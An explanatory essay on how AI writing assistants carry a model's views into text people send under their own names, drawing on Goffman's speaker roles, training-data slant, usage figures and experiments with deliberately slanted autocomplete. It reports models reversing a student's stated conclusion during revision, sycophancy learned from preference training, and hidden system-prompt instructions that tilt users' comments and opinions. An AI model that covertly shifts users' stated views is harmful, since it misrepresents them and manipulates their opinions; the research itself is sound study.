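# Whose views end up in text when an AI writes on someone's behalf

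## How a model's views can enter text written for someone else

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore write new text on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Many people use these models to write things they send or publish under their own names, such as emails, essays, reviews and letters to officials. A model used this way is a ghostwriting model. Readers normally assume that the person who signed such a text holds the opinions in it, but this is sometimes false.

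Suppose a school district plans to merge two primary schools, and a parent with no firm opinion on the merger asks a model, "Write a short comment for the school board about the merger. I'm worried about the bus ride." The model might write four sentences about the bus ride and end by asking the board to publish travel times before it votes. That comment expresses the parent's view and organises it better than the parent would have. The model might instead write in favour of the merger, praising the savings and the wider choice of classes and treating transport as one detail to manage. The parent never mentioned savings, so the approval came from the model. Or the model might oppose the merger outright and warn that it will divide the neighbourhood, which the parent has never believed. All three comments would answer the request, and a parent in a hurry could send any of them.

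A person's held view is the opinion they report when asked separately from the text, for instance in a questionnaire. The expressed view is the opinion a reader would find in the text. A text's stance is the side it takes on a question and how strongly it takes it. In the last version of the comment, the held view is a worry about travel and the expressed view is a strong stance against the merger. Voice means the habits of wording, tone and structure that mark a text as a particular person's. Fidelity is how closely a text matches both the person's views and their voice, and a text can match one well and the other badly.

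The views a person holds can also change. People often work out what they think while they write, and the parent might be persuaded by reading the comment in favour of the merger. The text would then match the parent's opinion, but only because it had changed that opinion.

### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) separated three roles that the word "speaker" combines. The animator physically utters the words. The author chooses "the sentiments that are being expressed" and the wording for them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation we assume that one person fills all three roles, but Goffman pointed to many established exceptions. For example, an interpreter at a public speech voices the position of a politician, who may in turn be committed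 to words that somebody else wrote. In an example from *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004), a press secretary speaks words that a speechwriter composed and for which the head of state is responsible.

Goffman was writing about speech, but his roles fit the school comment fairly well. The parent pastes the text into the board's web form and presses send, which is the closest equivalent in writing to animating. The model composed the text, so it is wholly or mostly the author. The parent is still the principal, because that role depends on whose name and standing the words carry. Goffman described the principal as someone acting in a social capacity, such as a group member or office holder, and the board will count the comment as one from a parent. The neighbours will hold that parent to it, and nobody can call on the model to defend it at the next meeting.

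Goffman's author chooses the sentiments as well as the words, whereas a typist chooses neither. A model that writes a whole comment from two short sentences has to choose both, and the parent ends up committed to those choices. Human speechwriters are in the same position, but they usually know the politician's record and can ask when they are unsure. A model often has little beyond the request. The remaining safeguard is that the parent reads the comment before sending it. That approval makes the parent the principal, but it is much weaker evidence that the parent would have reported the same opinion beforehand.

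### Completion, drafting and revision

The kind of help determines how much of the author's role passes to the model. *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defined its subject as communication in which an AI system acts for a person "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Those verbs correspond roughly to revision, completion and drafting. In revision, the model changes a text the user has already written. In completion, it suggests the next words while the user types, as many email programs do, and the user accepts or ignores each suggestion. In drafting, it writes a text from instructions.

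A model has the most room to introduce its own views when it drafts a text. Completion leaves less room at any one moment because the user has already begun the sentence, though a suggestion may arrive before the user has decided how to end it. Revision should be the safest, because the user's text already sets the stance and the model only has to preserve it.

Models do not always preserve a writer's views or voice when they revise text. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had several models revise essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that the technology's perks did not outweigh its drawbacks and that perhaps America was not ready for it. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct the grammar without changing the content, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh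 the benefits. This edit distorted the student's view by reversing the comparison, although the sentence still ended with America not being ready. Another student had joked that self-driving cars sounded like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to expand on the essay's ideas, replaced the joke with a line about "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality", which mostly damaged the student's voice. Abdulhai and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations, so they do not show how often such changes happen.

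Real users also mix the kinds of help. When Abdulhai and colleagues let people use a chatbot to write an essay, some asked it for the whole essay, and others wrote a first paragraph and had it write the rest. Some wanted their own points expanded or a finished essay reviewed. Others asked only for ideas and arguments. These last users may type every word of the final text, but the choice of sentiments, which Goffman made part of the author's role, has come from the model.

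### Where a model's default views and style come from

Any request specifies some things and leaves others open. The parent specified the topic and one worry, but not which side to take, how much feeling to express, what other reasons to give or what tone to use. The model had to fill these in with its defaults, which are what it writes when a request doesn't specify something.

A model's defaults begin with the text it learned from. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of web pages and other documents, and phrases and opinions that are common in that collection tend to become common in the output. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the political leaning of the open training data for three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between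 about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29.

The researchers then tested the models on 239 political statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, to distinguish consistent stances from answers that depended on the wording. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare, the correlation between the stances in the training documents and those of the models was 0.88, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means no such relation. The match already appeared in most of the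 base models, which had not yet been trained further to follow instructions.

The correlation covers only eight policy areas and does not prove that the documents caused the stances. The models are also far smaller than the ones most people write with. Labelling errors probably do not explain the imbalance, because on a test set of news articles the labelling models missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than measured.

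After this first stage, developers train the model on judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it produces more of the preferred kind. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the judgements. A rater who compares two comments to a school board does not know the parent, and can reward only what looks good in general, perhaps a courteous tone, tidy paragraphs and some acknowledgement of the other side. Everybody then uses the same adjusted model, so the same preferences shape the style of everyone's text. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that links this sort of training to a loss of variety in models' output. Ratings can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency called sycophancy. The preference data can have a political slant too. In the data for OLMo 3, Ceron and colleagues counted about four and a half left-leaning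 documents for every right-leaning one, although the two kinds together made up only 2.3% of the set.

The company that deploys a model can add its own defaults through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every user's message that users normally do not see. Much of the system prompt covers routine matters, such as the product's name or topics to avoid, but it can also include a position on an issue. If the school district offered a comment-writing tool on its consultation page, one line in the system prompt about the merits of the merger could tilt hundreds of comments, and a parent could not detect the influence from a single comment. Researchers have used similar hidden instructions in autocomplete experiments, setting the model to argue one side and then asking the writers for their own attitudes.

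### How much people use AI to write

The most detailed public figures concern ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a large sample of consumer conversations, so that no researcher read them. Writing was one of the three most common topics and the most common at work, making up about 28% of all messages, and 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied rather than write something new.

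The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* takes this to mean that ChatGPT serves a typical professional more as an editor than as a ghostwriter, but an editor can also change a conclusion, as the self-driving-car essays show. The two-thirds figure is also a loose measure of revision, because users may supply text they didn't write. David Deming, one of the study's authors, explained in a 2025 Harvard article that most of the "writing" consists of tasks like summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, and shortening or translating text. Editing and critiquing made up 10.6% of all messages, and translation made up 4.5%. Someone who has a report summarised for private use is not asking the model to write on their behalf.

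Writing is no longer the most common use of ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines usage data that OpenAI released in October 2026, based on a million consumer messages a month. Writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, behind practical advice at 28.1%. Total use has grown so much that a smaller share does not mean less writing. In the year to mid-2025 alone, work messages multiplied by 3.4 and other messages by 8, which implies roughly four times as many writing messages. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

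The newer series is not exactly comparable with the 2025 study because OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The series also leaves out accounts that organisations manage. Writing is more common in work than elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so its share across all use of ChatGPT is probably somewhat above 21.4%.

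Studies of narrower groups also compare how often people use AI to edit and to draft. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which 28% of researchers had used AI tools for editing and 8% for generating drafts. The gap is far wider in the disclosure statements that some authors attach to their papers, where around 80% report proofreading or editing and about 3.5% report text generation. This is probably because researchers admit to editing with AI more readily than to drafting with it. If so, disclosures understate drafting. The shares are closer when people write fiction and nobody objects to AI use. In one of the experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of participants' requests were for editing and 30% were for full drafts of a story.

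### Terms for reading the experiments

Usage figures cannot show whether a model moved anyone's stance, since a parent who sends a comment in favour of the merger may have favoured it all along. To find out, researchers run experiments. A control group is a set of participants who do the same task without the thing under test, here the model's help, and who show what would have happened anyway. Random assignment means that chance alone decides who goes into which group, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The effect size *d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

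*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If writers with a model average 4.75 on a seven-point attitude scale, writers without one average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium, and 0.8 is large.

In their essay experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with one available. They then divided the 55 by how much of the text each person had let the model generate. This second split wasn't random, because participants chose how much to use the model, so a difference between heavy and light users could reflect existing differences between those people as well as any effect of the model.

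## Autocomplete that argues one side

A model writes less of the text when it autocompletes than when it drafts, so autocomplete is a fairly demanding test of whether a model's slant can enter a text and then influence the writer's own opinion. Most experiments on this question use suggestions that researchers slanted on purpose, so that they knew in advance the direction of any influence.

### Restaurant reviews on a phone

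For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos built a system that suggests phrases as people type and trained it on Yelp restaurant reviews. Most online reviews are favourable, so they used equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one star to five. The suggested phrases still had an unintended positive slant. At the start of a sentence, raters judged the suggested phrase more positive than the reviewer's actual words in 164 of 263 cases. One possible reason is that even one-star reviews contain some positive phrases, such as a remark that a friend recommended the place. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

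Next the researchers skewed the suggestions towards praise or criticism. They asked 38 people to name and rate, in stars, four places they had visited, two better than average and two worse. Each person then reviewed all four on a phone, two with positive suggestions and two with negative ones. The instructions called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as advice on what to write. Raters scored every sentence for positive content from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, a gap about three-quarters as large as the one associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating.

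Negative content did not change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered slightly more praise than criticism. The writers' opinions of the restaurants may not have changed either. On average they raised their ratings by 0.27 stars after writing with positive suggestions and by 0.1 stars after writing with negative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 38 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small change of opinion.

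### An assistant with hidden instructions

Many people have no settled view on a public question when they start typing, like the parent who had to comment on the school merger, whereas a diner reviewing a meal already knows how it was. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people whether social media is good for society. They recruited 1,506 American adults online, showed them a mock Reddit-style discussion page, and asked for a reply of at least five sentences. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to receive suggestions favourable to social media, and 491 to receive critical ones.

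The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the editor sent the model what they had written so far, and a suggestion soon appeared in grey at the end of the text, letter by letter. The participant could press tab to accept it word by word, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

To make GPT-3 take a side, the researchers added instructions that participants never saw. Before the participant's text, the software inserted the question and an instruction to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model continued that argument, so the software inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on why social media is good (or bad). Raters who checked a sample found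 that 86% of the complete suggested sentences took the intended side, compared with 62% when the model finished a sentence the participant had started.

The experiment measured the views participants expressed in their posts separately from the views they held. Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence, marking each sentence as arguing that social media is good for society, bad for society, both, or neither. When two judges rated the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. Participants reported their own views in a survey after writing, which included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers avoided asking this straight after the writing task so that participants would be less likely to guess what answer the researchers were looking for.

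### How far the posts and the opinions moved

People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media. They used 28% of their sentences to argue that it is good and 38% to argue that it is bad. According to Jakesch and colleagues, participants with the favourable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" than those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and participants with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad.

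These figures describe odds, not probabilities, and the difference matters. If *p* is the probability of something, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A probability of 28% corresponds to odds of 0.39, and multiplying those odds by 2.04 gives 0.79. The favourable assistant therefore raised the share of positive sentences from 28% to roughly 44%. Multiplying the probability itself by 2.04 would have given 57%. By the same arithmetic, the critical assistant raised the share of negative sentences from 38% to about 55%.

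The ratios come from a logistic regression, which ordinarily yields odds ratios, and the other results confirm that these are odds ratios. The researchers also scored each sentence as +1 if it was positive about social media, −1 if it was negative and 0 otherwise. The control group averaged about −0.10, and each assistant moved the average by about 0.29, which puts the critical group near −0.39. If the probability of a negative sentence had doubled, 76% of that group's sentences would have been negative. An average of −0.39 would then require 37% to be positive, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

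With a standard deviation of 0.58, a difference of 0.29 gives an effect size of *d* = 0.5. Jakesch and colleagues call this large, although by the usual rule of thumb it is medium.

Most participants did not hand the writing over to the model, though they were paid $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes and had an obvious reason to accept suggestions and finish early. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help, used some suggested words in another 25%, and took 11.5% entirely from the model. About one in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. The assistants had more influence on people who hurried, moving the average by 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds. But they also moved it by 0.20 among people who spent four to six minutes (*d* = 0.34), so convenience explains only part of the effect.

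The assistants affected participants' opinions less than they affected the posts. In the survey, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Both effects are conventionally considered small, and are less than half the size of the effect on the writing. The comparison is rough, because one survey question is a cruder measure than a whole post. Still, many participants probably wrote posts that leaned further to one side than their own opinions did, so the posts represented them less faithfully even where their opinions had also changed.

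Few participants noticed the slant. When the suggestions supported a participant's own view, only 10% said they were not balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions contradicted it, 30% said so, and more than half still called them balanced. About a third of those whose view the assistant supported, and a fifth of those whose view it contradicted, thought it had affected their argument, which is fewer than the results would suggest. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so it is unlikely that people changed their answers mainly to please the researchers.

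The main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the writing, because they feared that people who had just stated a view would feel bound to stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed at the start, and these recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. But the experiment could not track how any one person's opinion changed, and it only approximately separated participants who agreed with the assistant from those who did not.

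### Four political topics and an earlier measurement

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, addressed this weakness in two further experiments with a team that included Jakesch and three of the earlier co-authors. Their article, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in some detail.

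In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to hide its purpose. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the group that wrote alone. The suggestions also moved opinions more than the list did.

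In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. This time the model was GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view," which the model continued by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Compared with their earlier opinions, people who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the model's side, while the control group did not move.

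This second experiment strengthens the 2023 result by showing that opinions changed from a recorded starting point, and by extending the finding to topics such as the death penalty, on which many people already have firm opinions. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately avoided such topics and left open whether the effect would occur on them. However, the half-point shift is an average on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. It could come from half the participants moving one step or from a few switching sides.

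Around 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions. According to Dolan, the shift occurred even among them. Williams-Ceci's wording is more cautious: attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", and mere exposure "may be enough". That wording would also fit an average shift across everyone who saw suggestions, even if those who accepted none shifted less than the rest. People who refuse suggestions also differ from people who accept them, since in the 2023 experiment those who disagreed with the model accepted less. The result is therefore good evidence that the shift does not depend wholly on copied text, but weaker evidence about how much reading suggestions can change attitudes on its own.

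### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's attitudes shifted any less than those of people who were told nothing. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who worked on both studies, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to help, partly because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

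Science News likens one of the warnings the team tested to ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. People have learned to ignore such notices, so a vague one would be a poor test of whether warnings can work. But the team told the other participants specifically that the suggestions were biased, and this did not protect them either. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

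Warnings may work better in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds, while the model tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists share. The model persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot's message is visibly someone else's argument, so a reader who distrusts the source can discount it. An autocomplete suggestion appears as the rest of the writer's own sentence, and once the writer has accepted it and changed a word or two, it is much harder to tell what to discount. This could explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in topic and in the kind of influence they used, so the comparison is only suggestive. Williams-Ceci's team has wondered whether a warning would work if it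 appeared next to each suggestion while the person was writing.

### What writers do with a suggestion

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how an assistant's suggestions influence a writer's opinion. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with the same kind of slanted assistant. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer played back a recording of each person's screen, paused it wherever a suggestion had appeared, and asked what they had been thinking. From these interviews, the researchers identified three steps in this process.

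They call the first one "attention capture." A writer who pauses is usually working out what to say next, and the grey text appeared during those pauses. One participant described the result: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same person started typing very fast so that the assistant couldn't interrupt. Participants also found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to compose one, so instead of working out what they thought about social media, they decided whether they agreed with the suggestion.

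In the second step, which the researchers call agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the text. Participants applied a low standard, accepting sentences because they broadly agreed with them, because the prose was good, or because nothing in them contradicted what they had planned to write. One had meant to focus on the positive side of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". As two participants came to trust the assistant, they accepted its suggestions more freely, and one of them stopped reading them to the end. Others found the suggestions irritating throughout, especially a trained writer whose plan they kept disrupting.

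In the third step, post-hoc personalisation, writers made the accepted text their own by shortening it, swapping "however" for "but", or adding an example from their own lives. One deleted "overall" from a suggested claim that social media is, overall, good for society, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit brought the sentence closer to that person's view, but it was still about whether social media is good, in the model's terms. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, and so still wrote about a topic the model had introduced.

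Participants felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they couldn't choose which ideas the autocomplete suggested. If the parent writing to the school board got only suggestions about savings and wider class choice, they might agree with every sentence and still send a comment that hardly mentioned the bus ride.

### How suggested topics reached the final text

Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and people's explanations of their own thinking are often unreliable. Bhat and colleagues therefore reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions that Jakesch's team had recorded in 2023, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction, news and contact with friends.

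The assistants saved people little time. On average, participants accepted 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the control group and estimated that ordinary pauses would account for 72 of those seconds. Participants seem to have spent at least another 37 to 42 seconds evaluating the suggestions, which fits interviewees' reports that the suggestions captured their attention.

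The mix of topics in the suggestions closely matched the mix in the finished posts. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced. Across the 20 topics and both assistants, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its frequency in the posts (*R*² = 0.85). When participants had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were 3.97 times as high. Some of this increase came from participants accepting suggested text, but the odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-written words about it.

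These correlations probably overstate the model's influence. GPT-3 continued whatever the participant had already written, so someone who began with cyberbullying was likely to receive suggestions about cyberbullying. The odds ratios cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the suggestion led the writer to the topic. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to them. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than the people without an assistant.

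### Why writing might change an opinion

New information may explain some of the change in opinions, but the way an argument reaches the writer also matters. A suggestion may contain a convincing argument that the writer had never considered. One interviewee said that they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. But in Williams-Ceci's first experiment, a list of arguments did not work as well as the suggestions. The comparison is imperfect because people can skim a list but tend to read words that appear just where they are typing.

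Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that information is enough. The effect of convincing arguments should build up gradually, but the posts already leaned towards the model's side in the first sentence, and by a similar amount throughout. This is weaker evidence than the list, because the posts included accepted text and the suggestions were slanted from the start. The posts could have leaned early even if the writer's opinion was changing slowly.

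The other explanations hold that the act of writing changes the opinion. One is self-perception theory, set out by the psychologist Daryl Bem in the 1970s, which holds that people without a firm attitude infer what they think from what they do. The parent might read over a comment in favour of the merger, recognise it as their own, and conclude that they support the merger. Post-hoc personalisation would make this easier, because a sentence feels like the writer's own when it contains their example. Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant most strongly influenced participants who often accepted its suggestions. But people who already agree with an assistant also accept more of its suggestions, so the pattern could arise without any change of mind. Self-perception also fits less well with a topic like the death penalty, on which many people already know their opinion.

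Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's words and beliefs conflict, could explain a change in a firm opinion. Someone who cannot take back the words may relieve the discomfort by adjusting the belief. But the interviewees mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, which leaves little conflict to resolve. One of them did notice having moved away from a neutral position and reported being "fine with it". If dissonance were the cause, warning people that the assistant was biased should also have reduced the change in their beliefs, because it gave them an excuse for what they wrote. The warnings had no such effect. Dissonance remains possible for the minority who wrote something they disagreed with.

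The remaining candidate explanation is biased scanning. After people spend several minutes thinking about one side of a question, arguments for that side come to mind more readily when a survey asks their opinion. One interviewee described something close to this, saying that a suggestion had turned their thoughts to the disadvantages and that they "started thinking less about the pros". Biased scanning can explain why people's opinions might shift even if they accept none of the suggested text, since they have still read and considered it. It can also explain why warnings fail, because knowing that the suggestions left out one side does not bring the missing arguments to mind.

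Biased scanning therefore fits more of the evidence than the other three explanations, though it is hardly established. As Williams-Ceci told Dolan, the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and several may operate at once. Researchers could try to separate them by having participants write down the best arguments for the other side just before the survey. This should remove much of the shift if biased scanning is responsible, but less of it if people have adjusted their beliefs to match what they wrote.

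### How far the findings reach

The evidence that suggestions change opinions comes largely from one group of researchers. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies from 2023 and 2026, and the third reused data from the first. The group has repeated its main result with different models and topics. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the group had already found the effect on a second topic when the first article appeared. The repeated results are unlikely to be due to chance, but a team that keeps using similar software and methods can repeat its mistakes.

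Other researchers have found clearer limits when suggestions are short and the writer's habits are strong. Baumler and Daumé III (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with a keyboard that suggested single words. The suggestions followed gender stereotypes for some stories, such as "he" for a doctor, and went against them for others. Suggestions against the stereotype sometimes led to significantly more stories that broke it. But participants overrode these suggestions far more often than the stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. The keyboard in that condition always suggested against the stereotype, so a realistic, balanced one would probably have had even less effect. The experiment examined the content of stories, not people's opinions, but it shows that a slanted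 model cannot easily reverse a strong existing tendency.

Suggestion length may explain some of the difference. Baumler and Daumé III cite work by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did. The 24-word phrases in Williams-Ceci's first experiment had room for a claim and a reason for it, which a single pronoun or adjective does not.

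*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, discusses a 2023 experiment in which students reviewed each other's work in German with an AI assistant. Their reviews showed no gender bias, but the assistant's suggestions had none for them to pick up, so this null result does not contradict the others.

The most important limit of the opinion experiments is that the researchers told the model which side to take. In 2023 they repeated the instruction inside the participant's own text because giving it once was not enough. Ordinary email programs don't do this. Their suggestions may lean different ways on different days, and they will often follow the writer. Slants can still arise by accident, as the positive restaurant suggestions did, and later experiments with social media posts have found directional bias, a shift of many people's texts towards the same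 side, in models that weren't told to take one. But the effect sizes from deliberately slanted assistants are closer to what an operator could achieve by adding a hidden instruction, and are not estimates of what everyday autocomplete does to people's opinions.

The participants were also strangers paid for a few minutes' work, and nobody outside the study was waiting for their text. A parent who will meet the school board and the neighbours has more reason to read a comment carefully before sending it. But participants used the assistant only once, while people who write with autocomplete every day see thousands of suggestions. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect or teach people to resist it.

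It is unclear how long the change lasts. Williams-Ceci's two experiments measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their own participants was probably temporary. Duration matters a great deal for the political worry behind this research. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an American election. A shift of half a point on a survey could do that only if it lasted until people voted and was large enough in some of them to change their vote.

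## Essays drafted or revised by a chatbot

The autocomplete experiments used models that researchers had told to take a side. Abdulhai and colleagues instead gave people an ordinary chatbot and let them use it as much as they liked. Those who relied on it most tended to produce essays that took no side.

### A trial on money and happiness

The trial had 100 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, who received $8 for a task of about 35 minutes. Each wrote an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The 45 people in the control group had to write without AI and knew they would lose the payment if they used it. The instructions for the other 55 described the chatbot as a writing partner they could question, bounce ideas off and get feedback from.

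Afterwards the researchers separated heavy users, who had relied on the chatbot to produce the essay, from lighter users, who had used it only for information or advice. The reported statistics imply 26 heavy users and 29 lighter ones. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it does not, or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group.

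This figure is a relative increase, which compares the gap between two shares with the smaller share:

relative increase = (heavy users' share − control group's share) / control group's share

A relative increase of about 69% could be a rise from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. In this trial, the reported test statistic is consistent with about 42% of the control group writing neutral essays, which would mean about 71% of the heavy users did, a gap of 29 percentage points. That is around 19 of the 45 people in the control group and 18 or 19 of the 26 heavy users. At the control group's rate, about 11 of the heavy users would have written neutral essays anyway, so the result depends on seven or eight people.

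Some of the neutrality came from the participants. One heavy user asked the chatbot for ideas and then gave it a thesis, that people need money for their basic needs but cannot find true happiness through money alone. The chatbot wrote the essay from this thesis, one paragraph at a time. Another asked it whether the topic was subjective or objective and then asked it the essay question directly. This participant requested an objective opening, a shift to a subjective view, a paragraph combining the two and a conclusion, but never expressed an opinion about money. The chatbot therefore used its default stance and concluded that the relationship between money and happiness was "multifaceted".

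### Whether the chatbot caused the neutrality

Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI, confidence in writing and past use of chatbots, but not whether money leads to happiness, so the researchers could not compare participants' essays with their earlier views. Abdulhai and colleagues take the result to imply that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, which goes further than the trial can support.

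Because access was randomly assigned, comparing all 55 people who had it with the 45 who did not avoids self-selection. If the lighter users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, about 56% of everyone with access wrote one, compared with 42% of those without. In a trial of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in six even if the chatbot had no effect. The 56% figure depends on the assumption about lighter users, and including them dilutes any effect on the heavy users. Still, the headline figure gets much of its strength from separating heavy users from lighter ones, and participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

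A stronger trial would randomly assign some people to have the chatbot draft the whole essay and others to use it only for advice. It would also measure their opinions some weeks before the writing task, as Williams-Ceci's team did in its second autocomplete experiment.

The choice of question also matters. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to whether money leads to happiness, and many people in the control group evidently thought so. A request to oppose a school merger might leave a model less room for neutrality. It is also hard to distinguish a neutral essay from one that gives a qualified yes, and here a model made that judgment. The chatbot also predates the current generation of models, which may take sides more or less readily.

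### Satisfied users and unfamiliar voices

The evidence about voice is stronger. Heavy users were much less likely than the control group to feel that the essay was in their own voice (*d* of about 1.4, calculated from the reported test). They also considered their essays less creative (*d* = 0.5). People who let a chatbot write for them may already care less about their voice, but that alone would hardly explain such a large difference in ratings.

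Their essays were also less personal. Compared with the control group's essays, they contained half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Heavy users more often supported their arguments with statistics, while people who wrote alone drew more on their own experience.

Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else. They also reported about as much trouble organising their thoughts and writing, so convenience does not obviously explain their satisfaction. Perhaps a fluent essay seemed good enough for a paid task that nobody would associate with them. The comparison included 71 people, so it could also have missed a modest difference.

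If people are just as content with text that does not sound like them, their approval is a poor check on fidelity and a poor training signal. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises for people's preferences, and argue that this is not enough to preserve creativity and meaning.

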